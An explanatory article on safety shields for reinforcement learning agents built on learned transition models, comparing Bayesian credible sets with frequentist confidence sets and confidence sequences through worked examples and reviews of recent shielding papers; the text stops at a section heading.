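# Bayesian and frequentist guarantees for safety shields built on learned models

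## Shields, learned models and two meanings of 95 percent

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a computer program, learns which actions earn rewards by trying them in an environment. Without restrictions, it also tries actions that do damage. A shield restricts the agent to actions whose computed risk of breaking a safety specification is acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. The shield in that paper can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or after, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one.

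In that first version, "safe" meant that a violation never happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) relaxed this to "only with small probability", because in an environment with randomness it may be impossible to rule out an accident. Such a shield needs the probability that each action leads to each outcome. In most applications nobody knows these probabilities, so the shield must use estimates. Statisticians have two ways to express how far off an estimate might be. A Bayesian puts a probability distribution over the possible environments, while a frequentist states how often the estimating procedure succeeds. Either can attach "95 percent" to a shield, but the figure means something different in each case.

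### Computing the risk of an action

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) of moving to each next state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

Engineers write the safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when. In two examples from Alshiekh and colleagues, the level of a water tank should never fall below one litre, and a valve, once open, should stay open for at least three seconds. These are safety specifications because any violation shows after finitely many steps and nothing that happens later can repair it. A small automaton can therefore detect violations. For the valve, it only has to count the seconds since opening. Pairing the environment's states with the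 automaton's states gives a larger MDP, in which "valve closed too early" is a bad state. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) use this product construction to reduce every such specification to the same task of avoiding bad states.

The shield then works backwards from the bad states. Let $R_k(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of hitting a bad state within $k$ steps from $s$. In a bad state it is 1 for every $k$. In any other state $R_0(s) = 0$, and

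$$R_k(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, R_{k-1}(s').$$

The risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$, with a horizon of $h$ steps, is $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, R_{h-1}(s')$. The shield permits the action if this risk is at most the threshold θ. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule, written in terms of safety rather than risk. If every action in a state fails the test, the shield permits any action within a small margin of the safest one, since the agent has to do something. Jansen and colleagues had earlier used a relative test, which blocks an action when its risk exceeds the lowest available risk by more than a set factor.

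*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three states in a row. In the first and second, the agent can make a careful move, which always reaches the next state, or a risky one, which ends in the bad state 10 percent of the time and otherwise reaches the next state. In the third, its only move has a 10 percent risk of ending in the bad state. The calculation works backwards from the third state, where the risk is 0.1. In the second state, the careful move has risk 0.1 and the risky move has risk 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The two moves have the same risks in the first state, because the calculation assumes that the agent will be as careful as it can after the current move.

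### What the threshold covers

A threshold of 5 percent can apply to one action, to the next *h* steps or to a whole episode (one complete run). The difference matters because an agent that takes fourteen actions, each with a 5 percent risk of immediate harm, has a better than even chance of an accident.

Looking further ahead helps, but Jansen and colleagues kept the horizon finite because the probability of a violation over an unlimited run is often one, and because errors in the model accumulate as the horizon grows. In their Pac-Man experiments, the shield looked ten steps ahead. With one ghost in a small maze, the share of games won rose from 4 to 84 percent. With three or four ghosts, ten steps were too few to keep the player from being encircled, and the player won hardly any games.

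Brorholt and colleagues varied the horizon with θ fixed at 5 percent. In an environment where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the trained policy crashed in 47.1 percent of episodes with a horizon of 6 steps, 13.2 percent with 50 and 1.5 percent with 200, while its average reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24. In another environment, where the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps, 40.1 percent of episodes were unsafe at every horizon up to 75, and none were unsafe at horizons of 100 or more. The horizon alone probably doesn't explain that jump. If the risk per step on the dangerous road were constant and added up to 40 percent over 100 steps, it would exceed θ after about ten steps. Either the harm on that road comes late, or the shield's learned transition probabilities contributed to the jump.

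Even with an unlimited horizon, the test does not limit the risk over the whole episode. In the example of three states in a row with θ = 0.2, the risky move has risk 0.19 in both the first and second states, so the shield permits it each time. An agent that makes both moves reaches the bad state with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271. The first risk figure assumes careful behaviour later, and the second leaves out the risk already taken. A shield that uses only the present state is called memoryless, and under a memoryless threshold test the total risk can exceed θ even when every probability in the model is correct.

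The gap is wide in practice too. Heck and colleagues tested a variant of the Jansen shield on a power-management task in which the agent serves requests from a battery. With a limit of 1 percent per episode, a reward-seeking agent behind that shield reached the bad state with probability 0.479, the same as with no shield. A shield that used the agent's history kept the probability to 0.010 while allowing 79 percent of the agent's choices.

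One remedy, from Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, is to give each state a safety level, the most risk the agent may still run from there. The first state's level is the risk limit for the whole episode. With every action, the agent assigns levels to the possible next states. The probability-weighted average of these levels may not exceed the current level, and no state's level may be lower than the lowest risk achievable from it. In the three-state example, the agent starts with a level of 0.2. If it opens with the risky move, the chance of immediate failure uses up 0.1, and the second state's level can be at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A second risky move needs a level of 0.19, so the agent can include it only as a random choice made about one time in eight. If the agent opens carefully, the level can stay at 0.2, which allows the risky move next.

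Heck and colleagues use a small example to prove that a shield cannot guarantee a limit on the risk of an episode without interfering with some safe policies. The agent is sent left or right with equal probability. On either side it can choose a harmless action or one that always leads to a crash, and the probability of a crash in the episode must not exceed 0.5. A policy that crashes on only one side is within the limit, but a policy that crashes on both sides exceeds it. When the agent is on the left and about to crash, the shield cannot observe what it would have done on the right. If the shield permits the crash on both sides, it fails to enforce the limit. If it blocks the crash on either side, it interferes with the policy that crashes only on that side, which is within the limit.

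The same fork shows why the timing of updates matters. Suppose the shield starts strict and loosens whenever the loosened version would still be safe. If it loosens in the middle of an episode, it permits the crash on whichever side the agent is on. Each version of the shield is safe on its own, but the agent always crashes. Heck and colleagues avoid this by updating only between episodes. They know the transition probabilities exactly, so the problem does not come from statistical uncertainty.

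### When the model comes from counts

If *P* is unknown, we can estimate each transition probability as a relative frequency, dividing the number of times action *a* in state *s* led to *s′* by the number of times the agent tried *a* in *s*. Jansen and colleagues built their model of the ghosts this way, from a tally of observed moves. Brorholt and colleagues update the estimates as the agent explores. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. By default, the system re-estimates the model from the accumulated counts every 1,000 episodes and computes a new shield from it.

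The risk that the shield compares with θ is now an estimate. An action tried five times without an accident has an observed accident rate of zero, so the recursion treats an accident as impossible. The minimum in the recursion tends to select whichever action has had the luckiest record so far, which makes the problem worse. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) built shields from raw frequencies and found that with small and moderate samples they frequently missed the required level of safety. Each measurement rests on 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the result is better evidence that these shields can fail than of how often they do.

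Exploration adds a second difficulty. The shield influences its own data, because an action it blocks produces no counts. Brorholt and colleagues point out that a cautious shield cannot distinguish an action that has proved dangerous from one the agent has hardly tried. They therefore let the agent pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5 percent of its steps. This improves the model, but the shield gives no protection on those steps.

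A shield built on a learned model faces two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment. If an action slips exactly 4 percent of the time, more data will not make it slip less or reveal which attempt will fail next. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance, such as not knowing whether the figure is 4 percent or 9 percent, and it shrinks as trials accumulate. The threshold θ limits aleatoric uncertainty by setting the largest probability of a violation that the shield is meant to allow. The error budget δ limits epistemic uncertainty by setting the permitted probability that the statistical statement about the model is wrong. A designer can choose the two separately, for example θ = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, or the other way round. Even with a small δ, the true risk of a permitted action may be far above θ if the statement about the model is wrong. Notation varies between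 papers. Jansen and colleagues write δ for the factor in their relative test, while Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues write it for the confidence level itself.

### One slippery action

An example with one unknown number shows how the Bayesian and frequentist statements differ. A robot crossing a wet ramp slips with probability *q*, and a slip is a safety violation. The value of *q* is unknown but the same on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The shield blocks the crossing until there is evidence that it is safe enough, so the evidence must come from a simulator or from supervised runs with someone standing by to catch the robot. After *n* trials, there have been *k* slips.

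A **posterior** is a probability distribution over possible environments, here over the possible values of *q*. The Bayesian starts from a prior distribution π(*q*), which states how plausible each value was before any trial, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed record:

$$p(q \mid k, n) \;\propto\; q^{k}(1-q)^{n-k}\,\pi(q).$$

In this calculation, the observed data are fixed and the environment is random. Two engineers with different priors will get different posteriors from the same trials.

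A **credible set** is a set of values that contains *q* with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. For a shield, the useful credible set runs from zero to an upper limit *U*. Given the prior and the trials, *q* is at or below *U* with probability 95 percent. In a full MDP, the set contains whole transition distributions. The posterior can also be used in other rules, such as the percentile criterion, which selects the policy with the highest value that is exceeded with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

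A **confidence set** reverses the roles. Now *q* is a fixed number, and the data are random, because another batch of *n* trials would have gone differently. The set is the output of a procedure that turns any possible record into a range of values, and the procedure must satisfy

$$\Pr_q\big(q \in C(\text{data})\big) \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for every } q.$$

There is no prior. Once the trials are over, the resulting range either contains *q* or does not, and the 95 percent describes the procedure that produced the range.

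**Coverage** is how often a procedure captures the true value when the environment stays fixed. It can be measured in a simulator by setting *q* to 6 percent, running the batch of *n* trials many times, computing a set from each batch, and finding the fraction of sets that contain 6 percent. This works for any procedure, including Bayesian ones. By definition, a confidence set has coverage of at least 1 − δ at every value of *q*. The coverage of a credible set depends on the prior and on *q*, and can be above or below 1 − δ. The guarantee for an ordinary confidence set also requires *n* to be fixed in advance. A shield that recomputes its bound after every trial needs a confidence sequence, for which the probability that all the sets contain the true value is at least 1 − δ.

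On the ramp, both kinds of shield can follow the same rule, which is to compute an upper limit *U* from the trials, with δ at 5 percent, and permit the crossing if *U* is at most θ, also 5 percent. Suppose the true slip probability is 6 percent. The frequentist rule, applied once after a fixed number of trials, would wrongly permit the crossing in at most 5 percent of repetitions on this same ramp. When the Bayesian rule permits the crossing, the posterior probability that the slip rate exceeds 5 percent is at most 5 percent. That probability is calculated over all the ramps possible under the prior, weighted by how well each fits the record.

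## The frequentist case: shields that are safe for every model in a confidence set

For a frequentist, the wet ramp has one slip probability, *q*, even if the engineer doesn't know it. A guarantee should hold for every possible value of *q*, including unexpected ones, because it is needed most when the ramp is unusually slippery. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) applies this standard to statistical model checking, which verifies systems whose probabilities must be estimated from samples. Several textbook intervals don't meet the standard, either because their coverage is too low with few samples or because it reaches 1 − δ only when averaged over the possible values of the probability. Meggendorfer and colleagues also avoid credible intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for Markov systems in general, though they don't object to these intervals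 when the prior distribution is known.

The standard is also appealing in practice because nobody has to agree on a prior. If a company builds confidence sets for a thousand different machines with δ = 0.05, on average at most 50 of the sets will exclude the true model, whatever the machines are like.

### From counts to intervals

Suppose the agent has tried action *a* in state *s* *n* times, and *k* of those trials led to *s′*. The observed frequency is $\hat p = k/n$. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded random quantities, gives the interval

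$$\hat p \;\pm\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The margin depends only on *n* and δ, so it is the same for an accident that never happened as for one that happened half the time.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution of *k*. Its lower limit is the probability at which *k* or more occurrences would have a chance of δ/2, and its upper limit is the probability at which *k* or fewer would have that chance. In closed form, the interval is

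$$\Big[\,B^{-1}\big(\tfrac{\delta}{2};\,k,\,n-k+1\big),\;\; B^{-1}\big(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2};\,k+1,\,n-k\big)\Big],$$

where $B^{-1}(x; a, b)$ is the *x*-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. The lower limit is 0 when *k* = 0, and the upper limit is 1 when *k* = *n*. Bayesians also use the beta distribution, but in this formula it is only a compact way to add up binomial probabilities, and no prior is involved.

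After 100 crossings without a slip, with δ = 0.05, the upper limit on the slip probability is 13.6 percent using Hoeffding's inequality and 3.6 percent using the exact Clopper-Pearson interval. After 50 slips in 100 crossings, the two methods differ much less, with Hoeffding's margin at about 14 percentage points and Clopper-Pearson's at about 10. The accident rates that determine what a shield permits are usually near zero, where the Clopper-Pearson interval helps most.

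For a single ramp the shield needs only an upper limit, so the whole of δ can go into one tail. With no slips in *n* trials, the upper limit *U* solves $(1-U)^n = \delta$. Setting *U* equal to θ = 0.05 gives

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\theta)} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4,$$

so 59 trials without a slip are enough to permit the crossing. On a ramp that slips exactly 5 percent of the time, a record that clean has a probability of 4.8 percent. If the robot slips once, the same limit takes 93 trials. In both cases the engineer must choose the number of trials beforehand.

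### Dividing the error budget

An MDP has many such unknowns. If 400 state-action pairs each have their own slip probability just above 5 percent, and we test each pair 59 times, about 19 of them will show no slips by luck. The shield will permit all of these, and an agent that searches for reward may well use some of them.

The usual remedy is the union bound. The probability that at least one of *m* statements is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities, so if each statement is allowed an error probability of δ/*m*, all of them are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. If 400 pairs share δ = 0.05, each is allowed 0.000125 and needs 176 clean trials instead of 59. The total rises from 23,600 trials to 70,400.

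| Statements sharing δ = 0.05 | Clean trials per pair, Clopper-Pearson | Clean trials per pair, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 600 |
| 400 | 176 | 1,798 |
| 253,125 | 301 | 3,088 |

These figures are for a one-sided upper limit of 5 percent. The last row corresponds to a gridworld with 225 states and five actions in which any state might follow any other. It has more than 600 times as many statements as the row above but needs less than twice as many trials, because the number of trials grows with the logarithm of the number of statements. The choice of interval matters more, since Hoeffding's inequality needs about ten times as many trials in every row.

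Meggendorfer and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by dividing δ more efficiently. When the samples for different state-action pairs are independent, each pair can have an error probability of $1-(1-\delta)^{1/m}$, which is slightly more than δ/*m*. In the example with 400 pairs, this saves one trial per pair. Using the structure of the model saves more. An action with only two possible outcomes needs one interval instead of two, and a transition whose probability cannot affect the answer needs no share of δ. Together, their improvements reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude in their experiments.

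The division covers only the statements made about one model at one time, so a shield that reuses the same δ at every update can exceed its allowed error probability over a learning run.

### The worst case inside the intervals

With an interval for every transition, the model becomes an interval MDP. The ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains every distribution over next states that stays within the intervals and sums to one. Robust value iteration repeats the backward calculation of risk, using the worst member of the set at each step:

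$$\hat R_k(s) = \min_a \max_{P' \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P'(s')\, \hat R_{k-1}(s').$$

The starting values are the same as before.

The inner maximum is easy to find. We start every next state at its lower limit, then raise the probabilities toward their upper limits, riskiest state first, until the total is one. Suppose an action can lead to a crash (interval 0.02 to 0.08), to gravel (0.05 to 0.20) or to a clear road (0.70 to 0.95), and that the later risk is 0.3 on gravel and 0.01 on the clear road. The lower limits add up to 0.77. Of the remaining 0.23, we assign 0.06 to the crash, 0.15 to gravel and 0.02 to the clear road. The worst-case risk is 0.08 + 0.20 × 0.3 + 0.72 × 0.01, or about 0.147. If the observed frequencies were 0.05, 0.12 and 0.83, the estimated risk would be 0.094. With θ = 0.1, a shield built on the frequencies would permit this action, but a robust shield would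 block it.

Brorholt and colleagues also tried an optimistic shield, which assumes the best member of each set. It lets the agent explore more, but it permits actions that are unsafe under other models the data have not excluded, so it cannot give the frequentist guarantee.

The calculation picks the worst distribution separately for every state and action. This keeps it fast but makes the result pessimistic, since the true environment is unlikely to be at the unfavourable end of every interval at once.

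### Why coverage of the model makes the shield safe

Suppose the true transition probabilities *P* lie in the ambiguity sets. Then the true lowest risk $R_k(s)$ is at most $\hat R_k(s)$ for every state and horizon. The two are equal at *k* = 0. If the inequality holds for *k* − 1, then for every action

$$\sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) R_{k-1}(s') \;\le\; \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) \hat R_{k-1}(s') \;\le\; \max_{P' \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P'(s') \hat R_{k-1}(s').$$

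The first step replaces each risk with one at least as large, and the second holds because *P* is in the set. Taking the minimum over actions proves the claim for *k*. So if an action's worst-case risk is at most θ, its true risk is too.

That bounds the risk of each permitted action, provided the agent is careful afterwards, but not the risk of a whole policy, because a memoryless shield can permit one risky action after another. To bound the policy's risk, the shield needs the safety levels from the previous section, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call violation budgets in their robust shield of June 2026.

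As before, the average of the next budgets may not exceed the current budget, but the shield now computes this average under the worst distribution in the set. The starting budget is at most θ. If the true *P* lies in the set, the expected budget under *P* never increases, so it is at most θ after *t* steps. No budget is negative, and every run that has reached a bad state has a budget of 1, so the probability of having reached a bad state by step *t* is at most θ. This holds for every *t* and every policy that obeys the rule.

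The only statistical step in this proof is the statement that the sets contain *P* with probability at least 1 − δ, and the rest is arithmetic. If the sets contain *P*, all permitted policies are safe at once, so the agent can try a million of them and keep the one with the highest reward, and the guarantee still covers it.

### The robust shield of June 2026

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues turn this argument into a complete shield. They first compute a function β that gives, for each state, an upper bound on the lowest worst-case risk achievable from there. The agent may randomise over pairs (*a*, *v*), where *a* is an action and *v* assigns each next state a budget of at least β. With current budget *y*, a randomised choice is allowed if

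$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,v)}\Big[\max_{P' \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P'(s')\, v(s')\Big] \le y.$$

The example with three states in a row shows how uncertainty about the probabilities restricts the agent under this rule. With exact probabilities and a starting budget of 0.2, the agent could open with the risky move. Now suppose that each 10 percent risk is known only to lie between 8 and 12 percent. The lowest worst-case risk from the second state is 0.12, so the risky opening needs a budget of 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.226. This exceeds 0.2, so the agent can include the move only as a random choice, about three times in four. If more data narrow the interval to between 9.5 and 10.5 percent, the move needs a budget of about 0.199, and the agent can choose it without randomizing. An interval a quarter as wide takes roughly sixteen times as many samples.

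Two theorems describe the shield when the ambiguity sets are given. The first guarantees that an agent that has obeyed the shield so far always has an allowed continuation, and that every policy that obeys the shield keeps the probability of a violation within θ for every member of the sets. The second shows that if β is exact, then for every policy that is safe in the worst case, some policy allowed by the shield earns as much reward. If β is only an upper bound, the possible loss of reward grows with the error in β. The second theorem needs a technical condition when the shield works on a simplified version of the environment, because the shield may fail to distinguish two histories that an optimal policy treats differently.

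Two more theorems carry the results over to an unknown MDP. Safety carries over whenever the learned sets contain the truth. The reward theorem bounds the loss against the best safe policy in the true environment, and it requires some policy that stays safe with a margin κ under every learned model. With discounted rewards, part of the bound has the form

$$\frac{T\eta + \Delta}{\kappa + T\eta + \Delta},$$

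where η is the largest distance between the true distribution for any state and action and a member of its learned set, Δ is the largest gap between the worst-case and true risks, and *T* is a number of steps that the analysis can choose freely. The bound goes to zero as the sets shrink onto the truth, but it says little at realistic sample sizes. Even if Δ is zero and β is exact, with a discount factor of 0.95 and κ = 0.05, η must be about 0.00015 before the theorem limits the loss to a fifth of the largest conceivable one. The safety theorem has no such weakness. It holds at any sample size for which a shield exists.

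In the experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair and built Clopper-Pearson intervals with an overall confidence of 0.95 (δ = 0.05) before training the agent. The samples came from a simulator, which can put the agent in any state and try any action without harm. In the gridworld with 225 states and five actions, 20,000 samples per pair would be 22.5 million in total. The shield protects the agent during training but not during this earlier sampling, so someone who has only the real environment still has to find a safe way to collect the samples.

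The experiments tested two versions of the robust shield, one where the designer knows which transitions are possible and one where this graph of transitions must be inferred from samples, assuming a minimum probability for every transition that exists. The test tasks were two variants each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with bombs and a Pac-Man game. Both versions met the required safety level in the measurements, and their rewards approached those of a shield with exact knowledge as the samples increased. With few samples, some tasks had no robust shield because even the most cautious policy had a worst-case risk above θ. The version with an unknown graph also needed a minimum number of samples to establish the graph.

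The tests were less demanding than this may suggest. Four of the six tasks allowed a violation in half of all episodes, while the ordinary Pac-Man game allowed 5 percent and one gridworld variant 1 percent. In the basic streaming task, a violation means choosing the fast transmission mode more than 50 times. That depends only on the agent's choices, so errors in the learned probabilities don't affect it. The three training runs had 15 test episodes each, and even 45 episodes without a violation would leave an upper limit of 6.4 percent on the violation rate, at the same 95 percent confidence. By the rule for the ramp, it takes 59 episodes without a violation to support a limit of 5 percent and 299 to support one of 1 percent. The proof is the main evidence that these shields are safe, and the experiments check only that the software does not grossly contradict it.

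The theory also lets the agent choose a budget for each next state freely, whereas the software adds the same margin to β in every next state, capping the result at 1. This keeps the safety guarantee but rules out some policies that the full shield would allow, so the reward theorems do not directly apply to the shield in the experiments.

### How point estimates fail

In the same experiments, the shield built on raw frequencies often earned good rewards while missing the required level of safety. In the ramp example, suppose the true slip rate is 10 percent and the robot has crossed 20 times. There is a 39 percent chance that it slipped at most once, which would put the observed rate at or below θ = 5 percent and lead this shield to permit the crossing. Among 400 such actions, it would permit about 157. The Clopper-Pearson rule permits none of them, because 20 trials are too few even with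 no slips.

Smoothing the estimates does not solve the problem, and it can make them too high instead of too low. Brorholt and colleagues tested a point estimate that starts from a prior weight of 10 on each possible outcome. For an action with two outcomes and no accident in 100 trials, this gives an accident probability of 9/118, or 7.6 percent, more than twice the two-sided Clopper-Pearson limit of 3.6 percent. In one of their environments, the agent has to get around a predator to reach a goal. In the run they plotted, the agent behind this shield hardly ever left the area where it started, whereas agents behind two robust interval shields found the goal. A point estimate alone includes no measure of how far off it might be in either direction.

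### A shield from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, May 2026) builds an interval-MDP shield for this setting. Because the dataset is fixed, δ needs to be applied only once, so an ordinary confidence set works well.

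They assume that the designer knows the transition graph, the unsafe states and the target states. The agent must reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. They divide δ among all transitions, compute Hoeffding margins, and permit an action if its worst-case probability of success is above 1 − θ. Their main theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a permitted action has a continuation that succeeds in the true environment with probability at least 1 − θ. It follows from the earlier induction over horizons, with success in place of risk.

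Because the shield is memoryless, this guarantee does not apply the limit θ to the whole run. It also does not ensure that the agent reaches the target, since each action only has to keep a good continuation available. If no action passes the test, the shield falls back on the actions closest to the threshold, and the theorem no longer applies.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin around the observed frequency, but Galesloot and colleagues also shift the centre of their intervals. They use the most probable value under a Dirichlet posterior, a Bayesian estimate that pulls frequencies towards equal shares. On their benchmark of random MDPs, with a prior weight of 5 and four possible next states, an outcome never seen in 100 trials gets an estimate of 4/116, or 3.4 percent. This shift is small compared with the margin of about 22 percentage points, and it shrinks with more data. Strictly,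 though, the inequality does not prove the stated confidence for the shifted interval. Widening the margin or centring the interval on the observed frequency would fix this.

Galesloot and colleagues add the shield to two methods of safe policy improvement, which try to improve on a baseline policy without making it worse. One method follows the baseline where data are scarce, and the other lowers the estimated value of actions with uncertain outcomes. The shield removes the actions it blocks from both methods and from the baseline. The team runs every experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks, with δ = 0.1, and reports the average return and the average of the ten worst runs. The threshold θ is 0.2 in three benchmarks and 0.01 in a Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states.

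The shielded methods did better than the unshielded ones with small datasets, but the difference mostly disappeared with large ones. The gain was largest in Pac-Man, where, at every dataset size, the average return of the ten worst shielded runs was higher than the average of all the unshielded runs. In Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, the shielded agent almost never had a negative return. With little data, it stayed out of the holes but did not reach the goal, which counts as a failure under the specification.

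These results show that the shield is useful, but they do not test its guarantee. Galesloot and colleagues infer safety from returns. A negative average return proves that the policy sometimes reaches an unsafe state, but a policy can earn a positive average and still reach unsafe states more often than θ allows. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from certified actions. With ten samples of an action in the random MDPs, the Hoeffding margin is about 70 percentage points, so few actions that might lead to a trap could pass a test with θ = 0.2. On the smallest datasets, the shield was probably often in its fallback mode, where it ranks actions by their worst case. That ranking can keep an agent away from unsafe states even when the confidence set is too wide to support the promised limit.

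## Confidence sequences that hold for a whole learning run

A shield built from a fixed dataset uses its error budget once, but a shield that learns alongside the agent rechecks its data many times and stops blocking an action as soon as the data look good enough. Each check is another opportunity for a dangerous action to look safe by chance and be allowed.

### Three looks at the same ramp

On the wet ramp, with θ and δ both at 5 percent, the exact upper limit is low enough to allow the crossing after 59 trials without a slip, 93 trials with one slip, or 124 trials with two. If the true slip probability is slightly above 5 percent, allowing the crossing is a mistake. An engineer who picks one of these three tests in advance makes that mistake at most 5 percent of the time.

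Suppose the engineer tests at all three points and permits the crossing the first time a test passes. The first test passes with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. The second adds 59 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹², or 2.6 percent, from runs with one slip in the first 59 trials and none in the next 34. The third adds 1.8 percent, from runs with two slips in the first 93 trials that failed both earlier tests and then had 31 clean trials. The chance of wrongly permitting the crossing therefore rises from 4.8 percent after the first test to 7.5 percent after the second and 9.3 percent after the third.

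With unlimited looks, the chance of a false pass rises to 100 percent. For large *n*, the test passes whenever the observed slip rate is about 1.64 standard errors below θ. The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far an observed rate strays from the true rate over an endless series of trials. The observed rate repeatedly comes close to $\sqrt{2 \ln\ln n}$ standard errors on either side of the true rate. That quantity grows without limit, so it eventually exceeds 1.64 or any other fixed multiple. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* to prove that, for any fixed-sample interval that contains the observed frequency and narrows at the usual rate, there are transition probabilities that the interval is certain to miss at some sample size, if δ is small enough. This result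 covers both Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals.

But the growth is very slow. With δ at 0.1 percent, the margin is about 3.09 standard errors, and $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ doesn't reach that value until *n* is around 10⁵¹. For a real shield, the increase in error probability over the first few looks matters more than the certainty of an eventual error.

A confidence interval checked only once can also fail if the agent's experience determines when data collection ends. An agent may abandon an action right after a slip and keep repeating one that has gone well, and blocking an action with a shield ends data collection for that action. The number of trials then depends on their results instead of being fixed in advance. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by finishing their sampling before training. It arises for shields that update during training, like that of Brorholt and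 colleagues.

### A bet against every slip rate

A confidence sequence is a series of sets $C_1, C_2, \dots$ with

$$\Pr_q\big(q \in C_n \text{ for all } n\big) \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for every } q.$$

An ordinary confidence set is correct with probability 1 − δ at each sample size *n* considered separately. A confidence sequence is correct at all sample sizes together with that probability, so the engineer may check the results after every trial and decide when to stop based on them. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds exactly when the sets are correct with probability 1 − δ at every stopping time, meaning any moment picked using only the record so far.

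One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a candidate slip rate *p*. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and announces a slip probability before each trial. After the trial, the capital is multiplied by the announced probability of what happened, divided by its probability under *p*. If the gambler announced the same value *u* every time, the capital after *k* slips in *n* trials would be $u^k(1-u)^{n-k}$ divided by $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. The gambler doesn't know which *u* will do well, so the solution is to spread the initial capital evenly over all values from 0 to 1:

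$$M_n(p) = \frac{\int_0^1 u^k(1-u)^{n-k}\,du}{p^k(1-p)^{n-k}} = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}}.$$

This amounts to announcing the probability *a* = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for the next trial. If *p* is the true slip rate, the expected factor on that trial is

$$p\cdot\frac{a}{p} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1-a}{1-p} = 1.$$

On average the capital neither grows nor shrinks, whatever has happened so far. A process with this property is called a martingale.

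By Ville's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The martingale can be treated as a gambler's capital in a fair game. If the gambler stops on reaching 1/δ or at a fixed deadline, whichever comes first, the expected final capital is still 1. If the chance of reaching 1/δ by the deadline were greater than δ, those runs alone would contribute more than δ × 1/δ = 1 to the expectation, which is impossible because the capital is never negative. The bound holds for every deadline, so it also holds for an endless run.

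The confidence sequence keeps every *p* against which the gambler's capital is still below 1/δ:

$$C_n = \Big\{p : (n+1)\tbinom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k} > \delta\Big\}.$$

The true rate *q* is one of the candidates, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it is ever excluded is at most δ. The even spread of capital has the form of a Bayesian prior, but the guarantee holds for every *q*, even if that prior is implausible.

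With no slips, the set excludes *p* once (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most δ. At *p* = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this takes 158 trials. A cruder method uses the ordinary upper limit at every *n* with an error probability of δ/(*n*(*n* + 1)). These probabilities sum to δ over all *n*, so by the union bound the total error probability is at most δ. This method needs 278 trials without a slip to exclude the same *p*.

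| Method, for an upper limit of 5 percent and δ = 0.05 | Clean trials, one pair | Clean trials per pair, 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample size, one look | 59 | 176 |
| Mixture over all slip rates, unlimited looks | 158 | 286 |
| Error δ/(*n*(*n* + 1)) at every *n* | 278 | 410 |

For one ramp, being able to check the results at any time requires 2.7 times as many trials. With 400 state-action pairs, the factor is only 1.6, because dividing δ among the pairs already accounts for much of the number of trials required. After one slip, the mixture needs 210 trials on a single ramp, compared with 93 for a fixed sample.

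The gambler could also spread the capital differently. With all of it on *u* = 0, the capital reaches 1/δ after 59 clean trials, the same number as in the fixed test, but a single slip permanently reduces it to zero. A compromise is to spread the capital evenly over the rates below θ. This rejects *p* = θ after 88 clean trials, and the capital can recover from a slip. That suits a single ramp, where the shield only has to determine whether the slip rate is above or below θ. In a full MDP, the shield combines several transition probabilities into one risk, so it needs a limit for each, and spreading the capital evenly over all rates is a more natural choice.

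### Planned looks, stitching and betting

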